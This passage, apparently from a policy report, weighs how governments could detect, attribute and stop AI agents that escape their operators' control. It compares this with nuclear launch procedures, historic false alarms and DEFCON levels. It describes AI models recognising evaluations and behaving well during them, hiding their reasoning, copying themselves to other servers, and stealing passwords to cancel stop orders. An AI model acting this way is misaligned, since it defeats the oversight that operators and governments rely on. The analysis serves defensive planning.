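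Repeating the incident may do little to show whether the threat is real. The Institute cites evidence that AI systems can adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, and that some conceal their reasoning from the tools researchers use to inspect it. In the invented example, the probability of a real escape is 8% after one alarm. Suppose analysts then give the model a follow-up test as good as the detector. If the model passes, the probability falls to about 1%. But if a dangerous model recognises the test half the time and behaves well when it does, the test catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 5%. A failure would still be informative, so officials should give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

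A test can show that a model is able to break into a bank, but not that it will try. Analysts look for a foreign army's intent in orders, speeches and intercepted conversations. An AI agent may leave a written record of its reasoning, which helps somewhat, but analysts cannot be sure the record reflects what drove its actions. Kent separated facts that are knowable but poorly known from those that nobody can know yet, such as whether Moscow would attack when it had not decided. Whether an agent has left copies on another server is knowable, and a search may find them. What the same agent would do next week, given a different task, may be closer to the second kind.

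### Attribution

Attribution means establishing who or what caused an intrusion. Investigators compare the intruder's methods, software, servers and apparent aims with those of earlier attacks. They add outside evidence, such as intercepted messages, payment records or security companies' private research. The most useful evidence is often a mistake by the intruder, such as a reused password or an undisguised connection.

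When an AI agent has carried out the intrusion, three explanations are likely to compete, and each would tend to leave different traces.

| Evidence | Foreign state | Criminals | Agent outside its operator's control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the commands | Servers linked to earlier state operations | Rented or hijacked servers, perhaps known from fraud cases | A developer's or user's own machines, with no sign of an outsider giving orders |
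| Apparent aim | Secrets or lasting access | Payment, or data to sell | Something that would help with the assigned task |
| Timing | May match a diplomatic or military dispute | Often suits the moment when a victim is most likely to pay | Begins and ends with a test, a training run or a user's job |
| Best confirmation | Intercepted communications or a human source | Payment trails and police work | The developer's logs, matched with the victim's |

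None of these traces is conclusive. A capable state could hijack a developer's test machines to make its attack look like an accident, and criminals sometimes work for governments. Investigators have often used attackers' working hours and the language mistakes in their code as clues, but an AI agent works at any hour and writes fluently in several languages. If a spy service, a gang and a malfunctioning test all use the same commercial model, their software may also look alike.

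Comparing the developer's logs with the victim's is usually the quickest way to identify an uncontrolled agent but, as the Hugging Face case showed, the developer first has to realise that it should look. Officials can take some steps before they have a final answer. Disconnecting the affected servers helps no matter who is responsible, but sanctions or a counterattack would need a firm attribution. Players in exercises have disagreed on this point.

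### The statement on AI and cryptography

On 2 December 2026, the US government published a short judgement about a possible AI threat. It came from the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity policy. According to the text on the NSA's website, American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that software or a website is genuine.

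The agencies then assessed, "in consultation with these technology companies", that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". This statement would still be true if the discoveries posed an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread threat in several years' time. The agencies did not name the companies or the affected cryptography, or describe how an attack would work. They gave no probability, no confidence level and no account of any disagreement. They assessed what AI can do, without claiming that an adversary had made the same discoveries or judging what anyone intends to do with AI.

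The NSA issued a more urgent warning the same day, saying that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. It told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Its guidance also told them to remove several older methods, including some widely used for websites and for signing software, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

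ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this as a disagreement between the agencies. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told the site that they were "answering different questions", which is more convincing. An adversary can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until it can read them, so even a discovery that nobody can exploit this year is already a problem for secrets that must be kept for twenty years. Still, the NSA covered AI and quantum computing in one warning, so readers cannot tell how much AI has added to the danger.

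It was also unclear which discovery the agencies meant. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published theoretical findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newer, quantum-resistant encryption. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery but would not say which companies had disclosed it, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

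The agencies had a reason to be vague, since naming a weak algorithm before its users have replaced it would help attackers. But they could have given a probability without naming the algorithm. They might have said that criminals were "very unlikely" to exploit the discoveries within a year, and explained in a separate sentence how much their confidence depended on the companies' own evidence. The directive covers intelligence analysis rather than joint press statements, so the agencies did not have to do this, but it would have spared banks and software companies some guesswork about how quickly to act.

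### The annual threat assessments

Each year the Director of National Intelligence gives Congress a public assessment of the main threats to the United States. These assessments have treated AI largely as a matter of competition between states. The 2025 edition judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Under the directive, "almost certainly" means a probability of 95% or more, which here applies only to whether the strategy exists and not to whether it will succeed.

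The 2026 edition of the US Annual Threat Assessment, published on 18 March, treats AI and quantum computing as central to national security and China as the most prominent competitor, according to Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026). Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, stressed when presenting it to the Senate Intelligence Committee that she was conveying the intelligence agencies' assessment (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026).

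Agencies that mainly do foreign intelligence naturally focus on rival states, but foreign intelligence collection is poorly suited to finding an American company's AI agents that have left their test environment. The 2026 edition also predates the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions. The next edition will be the intelligence agencies' first opportunity to give Congress a public probability for a serious control incident.

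### Does a small probability justify preparation?

Some experts think warnings about rogue AI are exaggerated. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that catastrophic misalignment is by far the most speculative of the AI risks they consider. They expect companies to discover that a system is unreliable in minor uses before trusting it with important ones. In a 2024 essay they also rejected attempts to put a probability on human extinction from AI, because forecasters have neither comparable past events nor an accepted theory to work from. They favour resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage from many kinds of failure or misuse.

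The Institute for Security and Technology argues that "even a five percent probability" of the worst case should compel officials to treat loss of control as a security priority. It offers 5% as a threshold for action, not as a measurement of the risk. In the directive's vocabulary, 5% lies on the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", and an official who heard either phrase might well turn to something else. Because these phrases describe only how likely an event is, analysts have to state the possible harm separately.

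The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to dismiss uncontrolled agents as science fiction. But most of them happened during testing, before companies had put those systems to important use, which Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite in their favour. Their objection to invented probabilities is also strong. The prior of 1 in 1,000 in the worked example is no better founded than 5%, and an argument based on a small chance of unlimited harm can justify almost anything.

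Governments can justify cheap preparation without settling the probability, though. Suppose that a loss of control would cost $100 billion and that a trained team on call could reduce the damage by a tenth. At a probability of 5% a year, the team would be worth up to $500 million annually. At 1 in 1,000 it would still be worth $10 million, enough to pay for a small night desk. But the difference between those probabilities could determine whether shutting down a large data centre on a suspicion is justified, because the cost of a shutdown is certain and could be far higher than the team's.

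## How nuclear command confirms a warning and authorises a launch

Since the Cold War, the United States has had procedures for deciding within minutes whether a reported missile attack is real and whether to respond. They are the most complete working example of the steps from first report to authorisation, so officials planning for AI threats can learn from them. But some of the procedures work only because missiles behave in known ways.

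Planners sum up the aim as "always/never", meaning that nuclear weapons must always work when the President orders their use and must never go off otherwise. The Defense Department's longer version, in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), covers authorised use and its termination, as well as protection against accident, theft and unauthorised use. These two requirements conflict. An extra lock on a missile makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it can also fail when the order is genuine.

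### From a heat signal to a conference call

Satellites give the first warning by detecting the heat of a rocket motor, and radars on the ground then track the missile. The military calls this "dual phenomenology", the use of two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. Something that fools one kind of sensor will rarely fool the other. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts how a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960, which led to a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have detected a launch, because there was no rocket motor.

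The data go to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado. Its commander judges whether North America is under attack and states a level of confidence. Officials have to know what that confidence refers to. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a White House memo (Odom, 1979), describes a radar track reported with "high confidence" a few weeks before October 1979. The track was accurate, but the object was space debris falling to earth.

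A warning then climbs through a series of telephone conferences, each bringing in more senior people. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate inquiry, described three:

- In a Missile Display Conference, duty officers at four command posts compare what they see. It ends when NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat.
- A Threat Assessment Conference adds senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President's main military adviser. They can order first steps to protect the forces, such as preparing aircraft to take off.
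- A Missile Attack Conference brings in the President.

The senators also counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, which dealt with harmless launches, sensor adjustments and similar events, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 for possible threats. Over those 18 months, duty officers evaluated a possible attack 147 times, or about twice a week. They went on to a Threat Assessment Conference only four times, and nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

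*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counts five Threat Assessment Conferences because it includes the false alarm of 6 June 1980. The senators' figure is probably right, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written on the afternoon of the alarm, records that officers had contained it at a lower level.

The first of the four shows how the check against a second sensor works in practice. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three west-coast radars had reported, again with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the rules, the duty officer should have started a further call with Brzezinski and the Defense Secretary.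 He hesitated because no second radar had confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had detected an old rocket body in a low orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that he could have connected the President instantly, but that the data would have been too uncertain for anyone to make a confident decision.

### From the President to the crews

If these checks did not rule out a threat, the President would join an emergency call with the Defense Secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service. They would describe the attack and the options to the President. A military aide who is always close to the President carries the "football", a satchel that reportedly contains prepared war plans. The President could pick one of these plans, ask for a different one if there was time, or wait.

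Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that in some exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, none of the key advisers joined the telephone call in time. That left the President alone with the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

To give an order, the President must prove his identity by answering a challenge from the Pentagon's war room with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The war room then sends the crews a message shorter than a tweet. It contains the war plan, the time to begin, a code that unlocks the weapons and an authentication code, which the crews compare with one in their safe. If the codes match, the crews assume that the President gave the order. However, the war room and a few alternate command centres hold the codes in the message, not the President, so a match proves only that the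 message came from someone with access to those codes.

The sensor times below come from Hart and Goldwater, the missile flight times from the Congressional Research Service, and most of the others from Blair. There is no official public figure for the warning centre's time, so the one used here comes from a false alarm.

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Flight of an attacking missile | About 30 minutes from Russia; about 15 from a submarine near the coast |
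| Satellite detection | Shortly after launch |
| Radar confirmation | Within minutes for submarine missiles; several minutes later for long-range land missiles |
| Warning centre's judgement | Just under 6 minutes in November 1979 |
| Briefing the President | Possibly as little as 30 seconds |
| President's decision | 6 minutes or less in some cases; under 10 including the briefing, by other estimates |
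| Checking the President's code | A few seconds |
| Writing and sending the order | A couple of minutes |
| Launch | Silo missiles within 5 minutes of the President's order; submarine missiles in about 15 |

If a missile from a nearby submarine would land in 15 minutes and the silo missiles need 5 minutes to get away, the order must be given within 10 minutes. If the warning centre took as long as it did in November 1979, the President would have about four minutes to decide. Blair calls this pressure "jamming" the President. The President can in principle refuse to be hurried, because submarines at sea would probably survive an attack and could retaliate later, but the exercises Blair describes still rehearse a quick decision.

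### Who can order a launch

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons, a rule known as sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the rule to Harry Truman. The Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff approved the July 1945 directive to bomb Hiroshima, which Truman had not initiated. He took control of any further use that August. Sole authority thus began partly as a restraint, since it took the decision away from the generals. In 1948 the National Security Council adopted a paper that left the decision to the President "when he considers such decision to be required", and the Defense Department reaffirmed the rule in 2024.

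In most military operations, orders pass from the President through the Defense Secretary to a commander. In a nuclear launch, the Secretary can advise, but Blair writes that he does not confirm the order and that the President does not need his consent. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs also advises and is outside the chain of command. Officers must obey only lawful orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

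Below the President, the two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles a nuclear weapon or its codes, and each must be able to recognise if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile post, two officers check the order and turn their launch switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Two officers in a second post normally have to do the same.

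Many weapons also have coded locks, known as permissive action links, which the United States began fitting in the 1960s to weapons kept in Europe. Crews who had the weapons but lacked the code could not use them. Commanders have sometimes worried more about a lock failing to open than about unauthorised use. Blair wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, the predecessor of Strategic Command, had for years set the codes for its silo missiles to all zeros. The Air Force has denied using such a code.

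Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave some commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, mainly in case an attack destroyed Washington or cut it off. This helped to ensure that the weapons could always be used when needed, but made it harder to ensure that they would never be used without authorisation. The United States rolled back the practice at the end of the Cold War because it could weaken civilian control. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few officers in a bunker could have launched rockets that broadcast the firing order to the remaining missiles.

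### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Software for simulating an attack had got into the live warning system during a test. Officers convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Ten fighter aircraft and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not on board.

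Within a minute, officers at the other command posts could see that something was wrong, because they also received some data directly from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the conference had dismissed the threat in less than six minutes and that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. Odom forwarded that explanation in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the all-clear came after eight minutes. Former CIA director Robert Gates writes in his memoirs that Brzezinski was woken at 3 a.m. and came within a minute of telephoning Carter, though historians have since questioned the story.

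NORAD afterwards required staff to warn everyone concerned before connecting the test computer to the live system. It also built a separate test site for $16 million.

The next serious alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD's staff said they had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The number of missiles displayed then changed at random and differed between command posts, and every false report came through NORAD's computers rather than directly from the sensors. Officers soon concluded that there was no attack.

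To end the alarm, the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference so that everyone would know there was no threat. Such a conference normally triggers protective steps, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again.

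Investigators blamed a chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check its lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD changed the format so that test messages no longer looked like warnings. It also installed a display that let its staff see what it was sending to the other posts, which they had been unable to do before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

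Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, since people had recognised the errors and could still have stopped at many later steps. GAO officials, however, told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are compatible, because starting a bomber's engines falls far short of launching an attack but is visible to the other side. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same faults could have ended worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

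On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors the alarm was a malfunction, though he could not be certain. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had found nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

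In January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket off Norway that looked like the opening of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said it had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Confirmation from a second sensor would not have helped, because the rocket was real and sensors cannot show why it was launched.

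### Applying the procedure to an AI incident

Suppose officials tried to handle the night staff's report, of agents inside another firm's servers, as NORAD would handle a missile.

Officials would first look for a second sensor of a different kind, such as the victim's traffic records, a cloud company's billing records or a data centre's electricity use. These would be especially useful for checking a claim that someone had shut a model down, because a machine that draws no power is not running anything. They would be less useful for ruling out a threat. A missile aimed at Oregon has to cross certain radar beams at certain times, so an empty radar screen is strong evidence that there is no missile. But an agent that has copied itself to a rented server may leave no trace in the records officials can see, so the lack of a second signal proves little.

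The officials would also want raw data. In 1979 and 1980, officers caught the errors quickly because they could compare NORAD's processed picture with readings that had not passed through its computers. An agency that received only a developer's summary could not make that comparison.

Next they would compare the event with the kind of attack they expected. The satellites matched each heat signal against earlier Soviet launches, and Petrov relied on his idea of what a first strike would look like. Analysts can judge how a loss of control would begin only from the incidents of 2026 and some laboratory tests. If they expected the next one to resemble the Hugging Face attack, they could easily dismiss one that did not. Hart and Goldwater similarly wondered whether NORAD's crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data.

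Timing is perhaps the largest difference. A missile's flight time sets the deadline for responding to a warning, and if the deadline passes without an impact, that can show the alarm was false. In an AI incident nobody knows the deadline. Agents could do serious damage within seconds, before any conference has started, yet the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks. The nuclear timetable would be too slow for the first kind of incident and would put officials under needless pressure in the second. They would do better to ask at the start what will get worse in the next hour if they wait, and to order quickly only the measures that would prevent it.

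The practice of holding conferences would transfer well to AI emergencies. Duty officers held thousands of routine calls in 18 months, so they knew one another's equipment and rarely had to disturb anyone senior. Odom, on the White House end, was reassured that the switchboard alerted him at the lowest level of warning two or three times a year, because this showed that the connection worked. An AI duty network that never held routine calls would not discover wrong phone numbers until an emergency. But in June 1980, a call meant to end the alarm triggered the launch of an aircraft. Planners should therefore ensure that convening a meeting does not automatically trigger anything that outsiders could take for an attack.

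Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who judge whether an attack is happening remain separate from those who respond to it. Government bodies can follow this advice for AI, although they would need to take some care with the NSA and Cyber Command, which have had the same head for most of Cyber Command's existence. Developers cannot follow it fully, because the company that first assesses an incident must also stop its own agents.

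### Easy to stop, hard to release

Most nuclear safeguards are designed to prevent wrongful use. If a code fails to match or a second officer disagrees, the launch does not go ahead, which in peacetime is nearly always the safe result. If the same safeguards were applied unchanged to an order to stop a dangerous AI, any failed check would leave it running. They are much better suited to an order to release an AI or to restart one after an incident.

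| Device | Releasing or restarting an AI | Stopping an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two keys | Two people must agree | Either person can stop it alone |
| Authentication | Check the order before acting | Check it, but pause first if a pause is cheap |
| Independent confirmation | Require it | Require it only before a measure that is costly, or that affects other people's systems |
| Coded lock | Useful for stored models and the hardware they run on | Reverse it: the system stops unless someone renews its permission to run |
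| Advance delegation | Avoid it | Use it for narrow measures that people can undo |

Authentication may matter even more for AI than for missiles. An intruder who forged a stop order might shut down a hospital's systems or a competitor's business. An AI agent that stole an administrator's password might cancel a stop order or send a false all-clear. Sending emergency orders only through networks that agents can reach would therefore be unwise. The nuclear system keeps its codes on printed cards and in locked safes, where a program cannot read them.

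Coded locks are harder to apply to AI because a model can be copied. A warhead's lock moves with the warhead, but if someone steals a model's weights, or an agent copies them to another machine, a lock on the original machine does not affect the copy. Locks built into chips might limit where a copy could run, but only if the copy needed those chips. The renewable permission in the table has the same weakness. It stops a system that has lost contact with its operator, unless the system has moved to a computer that does not require that permission.

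Giving someone advance authority to stop an AI system is less risky than giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, as Eisenhower did, because a nuclear strike cannot be reversed. If a night manager pauses a training run by mistake, the company can usually resume it in the morning, having lost some computing time. The risk rises once other people depend on the system. Stopping a model that helps run a power grid could injure people, so whoever delegates the power to stop it should first make sure that the grid can operate without it.

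Military measures need the stricter treatment even though their purpose is to stop an AI. A missile strike on a foreign data centre is an irreversible use of force, even if it is called a shutdown, and so is a cyber operation that could spread beyond its target. The requirement for two keys and independent confirmation should therefore depend on how much harm a mistaken order would do, rather than on whether the order is to stop something or start it.

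### One decision-maker or several

Supporters of sole authority argue that it keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons with an elected civilian and lets the country respond before an attack destroys its command system. A rival might be more tempted to strike if it expected a committee to debate for an hour. Defenders of prompt launch options add that the President can also choose to wait, and that he and his advisers would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

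Critics object that the procedure has checks to ensure that the military carries out the President's orders properly but few to certify that an attack is justified (*Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*). A President could be ill, drunk, mistaken or malicious, and the biscuit would still verify his identity. The NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* observes that no statute limits the President's power to use nuclear weapons and that the procedures favour speed over consultation. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

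Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, would give up both first use and launching on a warning, the two situations in which he considers the power most dangerous. Other reformers would involve more people in the decision. One bill would forbid a President to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised their first use. Blair worries that this could take too long if an enemy strike looked imminent. He is more sympathetic to a proposal by the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, under which the Defense Secretary would confirm that a first-use order came from the President and the Attorney General would certify that it was legal. Both plans leave the President free to retaliate alone, because most critics accept that nobody could consult Congress in ten minutes.

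The best argument for a single decision-maker is the short flight time of a missile, and that argument is much weaker for an AI threat when officials have hours or days to act. An order to bomb a foreign data centre, or to disconnect a large part of the internet, resembles a nuclear first strike more than it resembles retaliation. The Betts and Waxman rule would suit such an order, but a technical official should also confirm that the dangerous model is running on the target and that destroying the target would stop it. Otherwise the President could give a genuine and lawful order that achieved nothing.

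Requiring a second signature has drawbacks too. A hesitant Attorney General could delay an urgent measure, and some AI incidents may leave only minutes to respond. For those, it would be safer to rely on narrow measures that officials had delegated in advance than to let one person order a drastic one on the first report. Each official whose consent the rule required would also need a named deputy, so that one unreachable official could not block the order.

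Sole authority would be a poor model for ordinary shutdowns because it would give too few people the power to act. When a gunman wounded Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his code card, and the FBI later found it in a hospital bin. A launch from submarines could have waited until the card was found, but an AI agent that was still copying itself would have to be halted sooner, so several people would each need the authority to order the shutdown.

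## What DEFCON levels order and who can change them

Only the President can order a nuclear launch, but either the President or the Defense Secretary can put forces on alert. Defense Secretaries Thomas Gates and Donald Rumsfeld did so in May 1960 and on 11 September 2001, respectively, using DEFCON, short for "defense readiness condition".

### The five levels

Until 1959 American commands used different alert scales, so an urgent order from Washington could have meant something different to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a common scale on 25 August 1959 and brought it into force on 1 November, according to a NORAD history of the period. NORAD also answered to Canada and could not simply adopt the new scale, so it kept its own alert conditions for the time being and drew up a table matching them to the new levels.

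The descriptions below follow the Joint Chiefs' 1959 memorandum, as quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025). Commanders use the code names in exercises so nobody mistakes a drill for a real order.

| Level | Exercise name | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness, which forces can keep up indefinitely while they train and equip |
| 4 | Double Take | A closer intelligence watch and continuing analysis of the area of tension |
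| 3 | Round House | Some forces become readier than normal; units may cancel leave and recall their people |
| 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum, perhaps with some deployments and civil measures |
| 1 | Cocked Pistol | The highest state of preparation to carry out war plans |

These definitions are loose. The 1959 wording sets no deadlines and does not mention nuclear weapons, and the detail is in each command's plans. Popular versions of the table often add deadlines, such as having aircraft ready in 15 minutes at DEFCON 3.

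The system also has two emergency conditions for an attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*. A defense emergency covers a major attack on US forces overseas or on allies, or any open attack on the United States. An air defense emergency applies when an attack on North America by aircraft or missiles is probable, imminent or under way.

DEFCON 1 is the gravest level, though people often say "DEFCON 5" when they mean a crisis. The United States is not known to have ever declared DEFCON 1. Different US forces can be at different levels at the same time. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes at Panmunjom, US forces in South Korea went to DEFCON 3 while forces elsewhere did not. The Pentagon keeps current levels secret, so websites that display one are guessing.

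### Who can change a level

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) set out the chain of command in their emergency procedures. The "National Command Authorities" were the President and the Defense Secretary, along with any deputies or successors. Their orders passed through the Joint Chiefs to the heads of the major commands. A 1986 law took the Joint Chiefs out of the chain of command, but the President can still send orders through their Chairman.

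What a commander may do alone is harder to establish. The 1984 edition of the procedures has a section headed "Authority to Declare", but censors removed its text before releasing the document. Older records show that in 1959 NORAD's commander could declare "Air Defense Readiness", which NORAD's table matched to DEFCON 1. The Federation of American Scientists also says NORAD's commander declares an air defense emergency.

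Under an agreement that took effect in October 1959, the American and Canadian governments would consult before raising NORAD's readiness during an international political crisis. They would also decide together whether to announce the change and how to word the announcement. Consultation makes sense in a diplomatic crisis, which usually leaves the two governments time to confer, whereas a commander who sees bombers approaching cannot wait for them.

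The 1959 arrangements also complicate the rule that an alert level does not authorise action. Once NORAD's commander declared Air Defense Readiness, American fighters carrying nuclear rockets could enter Canadian airspace, because the two governments had agreed in advance that the declaration would permit it. The fighters still needed authority to fire. Anyone who designs an alert scale for AI should list such permissions openly. Otherwise an official who raised the alert level only to recall staff might unknowingly let a cyber team enter foreign networks.

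### Cuba, October 1962

In mid-October 1962, American analysts identified Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba from aerial photographs. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and most US forces went to DEFCON 3. Two days later his administration moved Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, to DEFCON 2.

The Federation of American Scientists dates this second step to 23 October, but a note of the White House staff meeting on 24 October contradicts that. According to the note, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the record, October 24* (1962), every command was still at DEFCON 3 and SAC would go to DEFCON 2 at 10 a.m.

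At DEFCON 2, SAC had 92.5% of its weapon systems ready to launch within an hour, including about 1,479 strike aircraft and 182 missiles. The force had 2,962 nuclear weapons. SAC also expanded its airborne alert to an eighth of the bomber force, which kept an average of 65 aircraft in the air within reach of Soviet targets. SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, had orders to raise the alert, but he chose to broadcast it to his crews over an uncoded radio channel that Soviet listeners could hear.

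The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until 15 November, while the two governments argued over Soviet bombers still in Cuba. On 28 November the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) reported that the airborne alert had ended and that commands could return to DEFCON 5 unless a particular situation required otherwise. *Memorandum from General Taylor to McNamara, December 26* (1962) records that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had approved the lower levels. In it, the Joint Chiefs were still proposing to bring the forces committed to Cuba back to roughly normal readiness, two months after Khrushchev's agreement.

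### The Middle East, October 1973

On 24 October 1973, late in the Arab-Israeli war, Leonid Brezhnev warned Washington that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. He proposed sending troops to separate the Israelis from an Egyptian army they had trapped. The CIA had also reported that a Soviet ship might be taking nuclear weapons to Egypt.

A few senior officials met at the White House that night. Early on 25 October, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Henry Kissinger, who was both Secretary of State and national security adviser, ordered US forces to DEFCON 3, according to Burr (2009), a historian at the National Security Archive. Kissinger discussed the alert by telephone with the British ambassador at 1:03 a.m.

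Accounts of President Nixon's part differ. The Nixon Foundation (2014) credits him with raising the alert. It quotes his memoirs, in which he says he told his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, to meet Kissinger and plan a firm response because the situation called for action, "even the shock of a military alert". Burr wrote that Nixon was "apparently indisposed" and may have played no role. Burr and Kimball (2022) say in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that he was drunk after setbacks in the Watergate scandal and took no part in the decision.

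Even by his own account, Nixon left the meeting to others, so the choice of DEFCON 3 was probably theirs. It is less clear whether he had approved an alert beforehand. The main evidence that he did is his own account, published after he had resigned. Kissinger could not have given the order alone, but Schlesinger was one of the two people entitled to give it, so it was probably valid even if Nixon had not approved it.

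The alert also showed that SAC had too few generals to fill its emergency posts. At DEFCON 3, five generals had to report for duty on flying command posts in Nebraska, and three more had to go to a base in South Dakota, according to a history by Strategic Air Command (1974). SAC let the generals it chose for these duties stay at their usual stations and wait by the telephone. This worked in Nebraska, where the headquarters and the aircraft shared a base. But SAC's operations chief concluded that the lack of generals in South Dakota would have hampered the launch or dispersal of the command aircraft. In December SAC gave the duty to the holders of six specified jobs.

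Brezhnev did not send the troops. Burr and Kimball think he was bluffing and Washington overreacted, while Nixon presented the alert as a necessary show of resolve. The outcome fits both views. SAC returned to normal on 26 October, most forces in Europe on 31 October, and the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean on 17 November.

### 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, officials knew that hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, but not who had sent them or whether more attacks were coming. Rumsfeld ordered DEFCON 3 and told forces to stand by for a possible move to DEFCON 2. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, later recalled telling President Putin that American forces were going on alert. She said he replied that Russia was cancelling its own exercises. The Pentagon lowered the level to DEFCON 4 on 14 September.

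The alert prepared US forces in case a foreign state was involved or tried to take advantage of the confusion. It did not apply to the thousands of airliners still in the air, any of which might have been hijacked. The Federal Aviation Administration, a civilian regulator, ordered them to land.

### What an alert costs and who notices

Agreeing the actions beforehand lets an alert take effect quickly, but the shortage of generals in 1973 shows that a plan can look complete and still fail. An AI alert plan could easily have the same fault if several agencies relied on the same few engineers.

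Higher alert levels also reduce crews' training time and are expensive to sustain, since aircraft on alert still need fuel and maintenance. When planners proposed raising readiness in October 1969, Wheeler (1969), then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Defense Secretary in a memorandum that the effect on the budget would be kept under review.

Kissinger had expected the 1973 alert to stay secret, but word spread from military units to reporters, and by 26 October the *New York Times* was explaining the five levels. A large alert cannot stay hidden because too many people have to change their plans at once. The Air Force still censored references to the 1973 alert in a history released in 2009, saying that disclosure would cause "serious damage to the national security".

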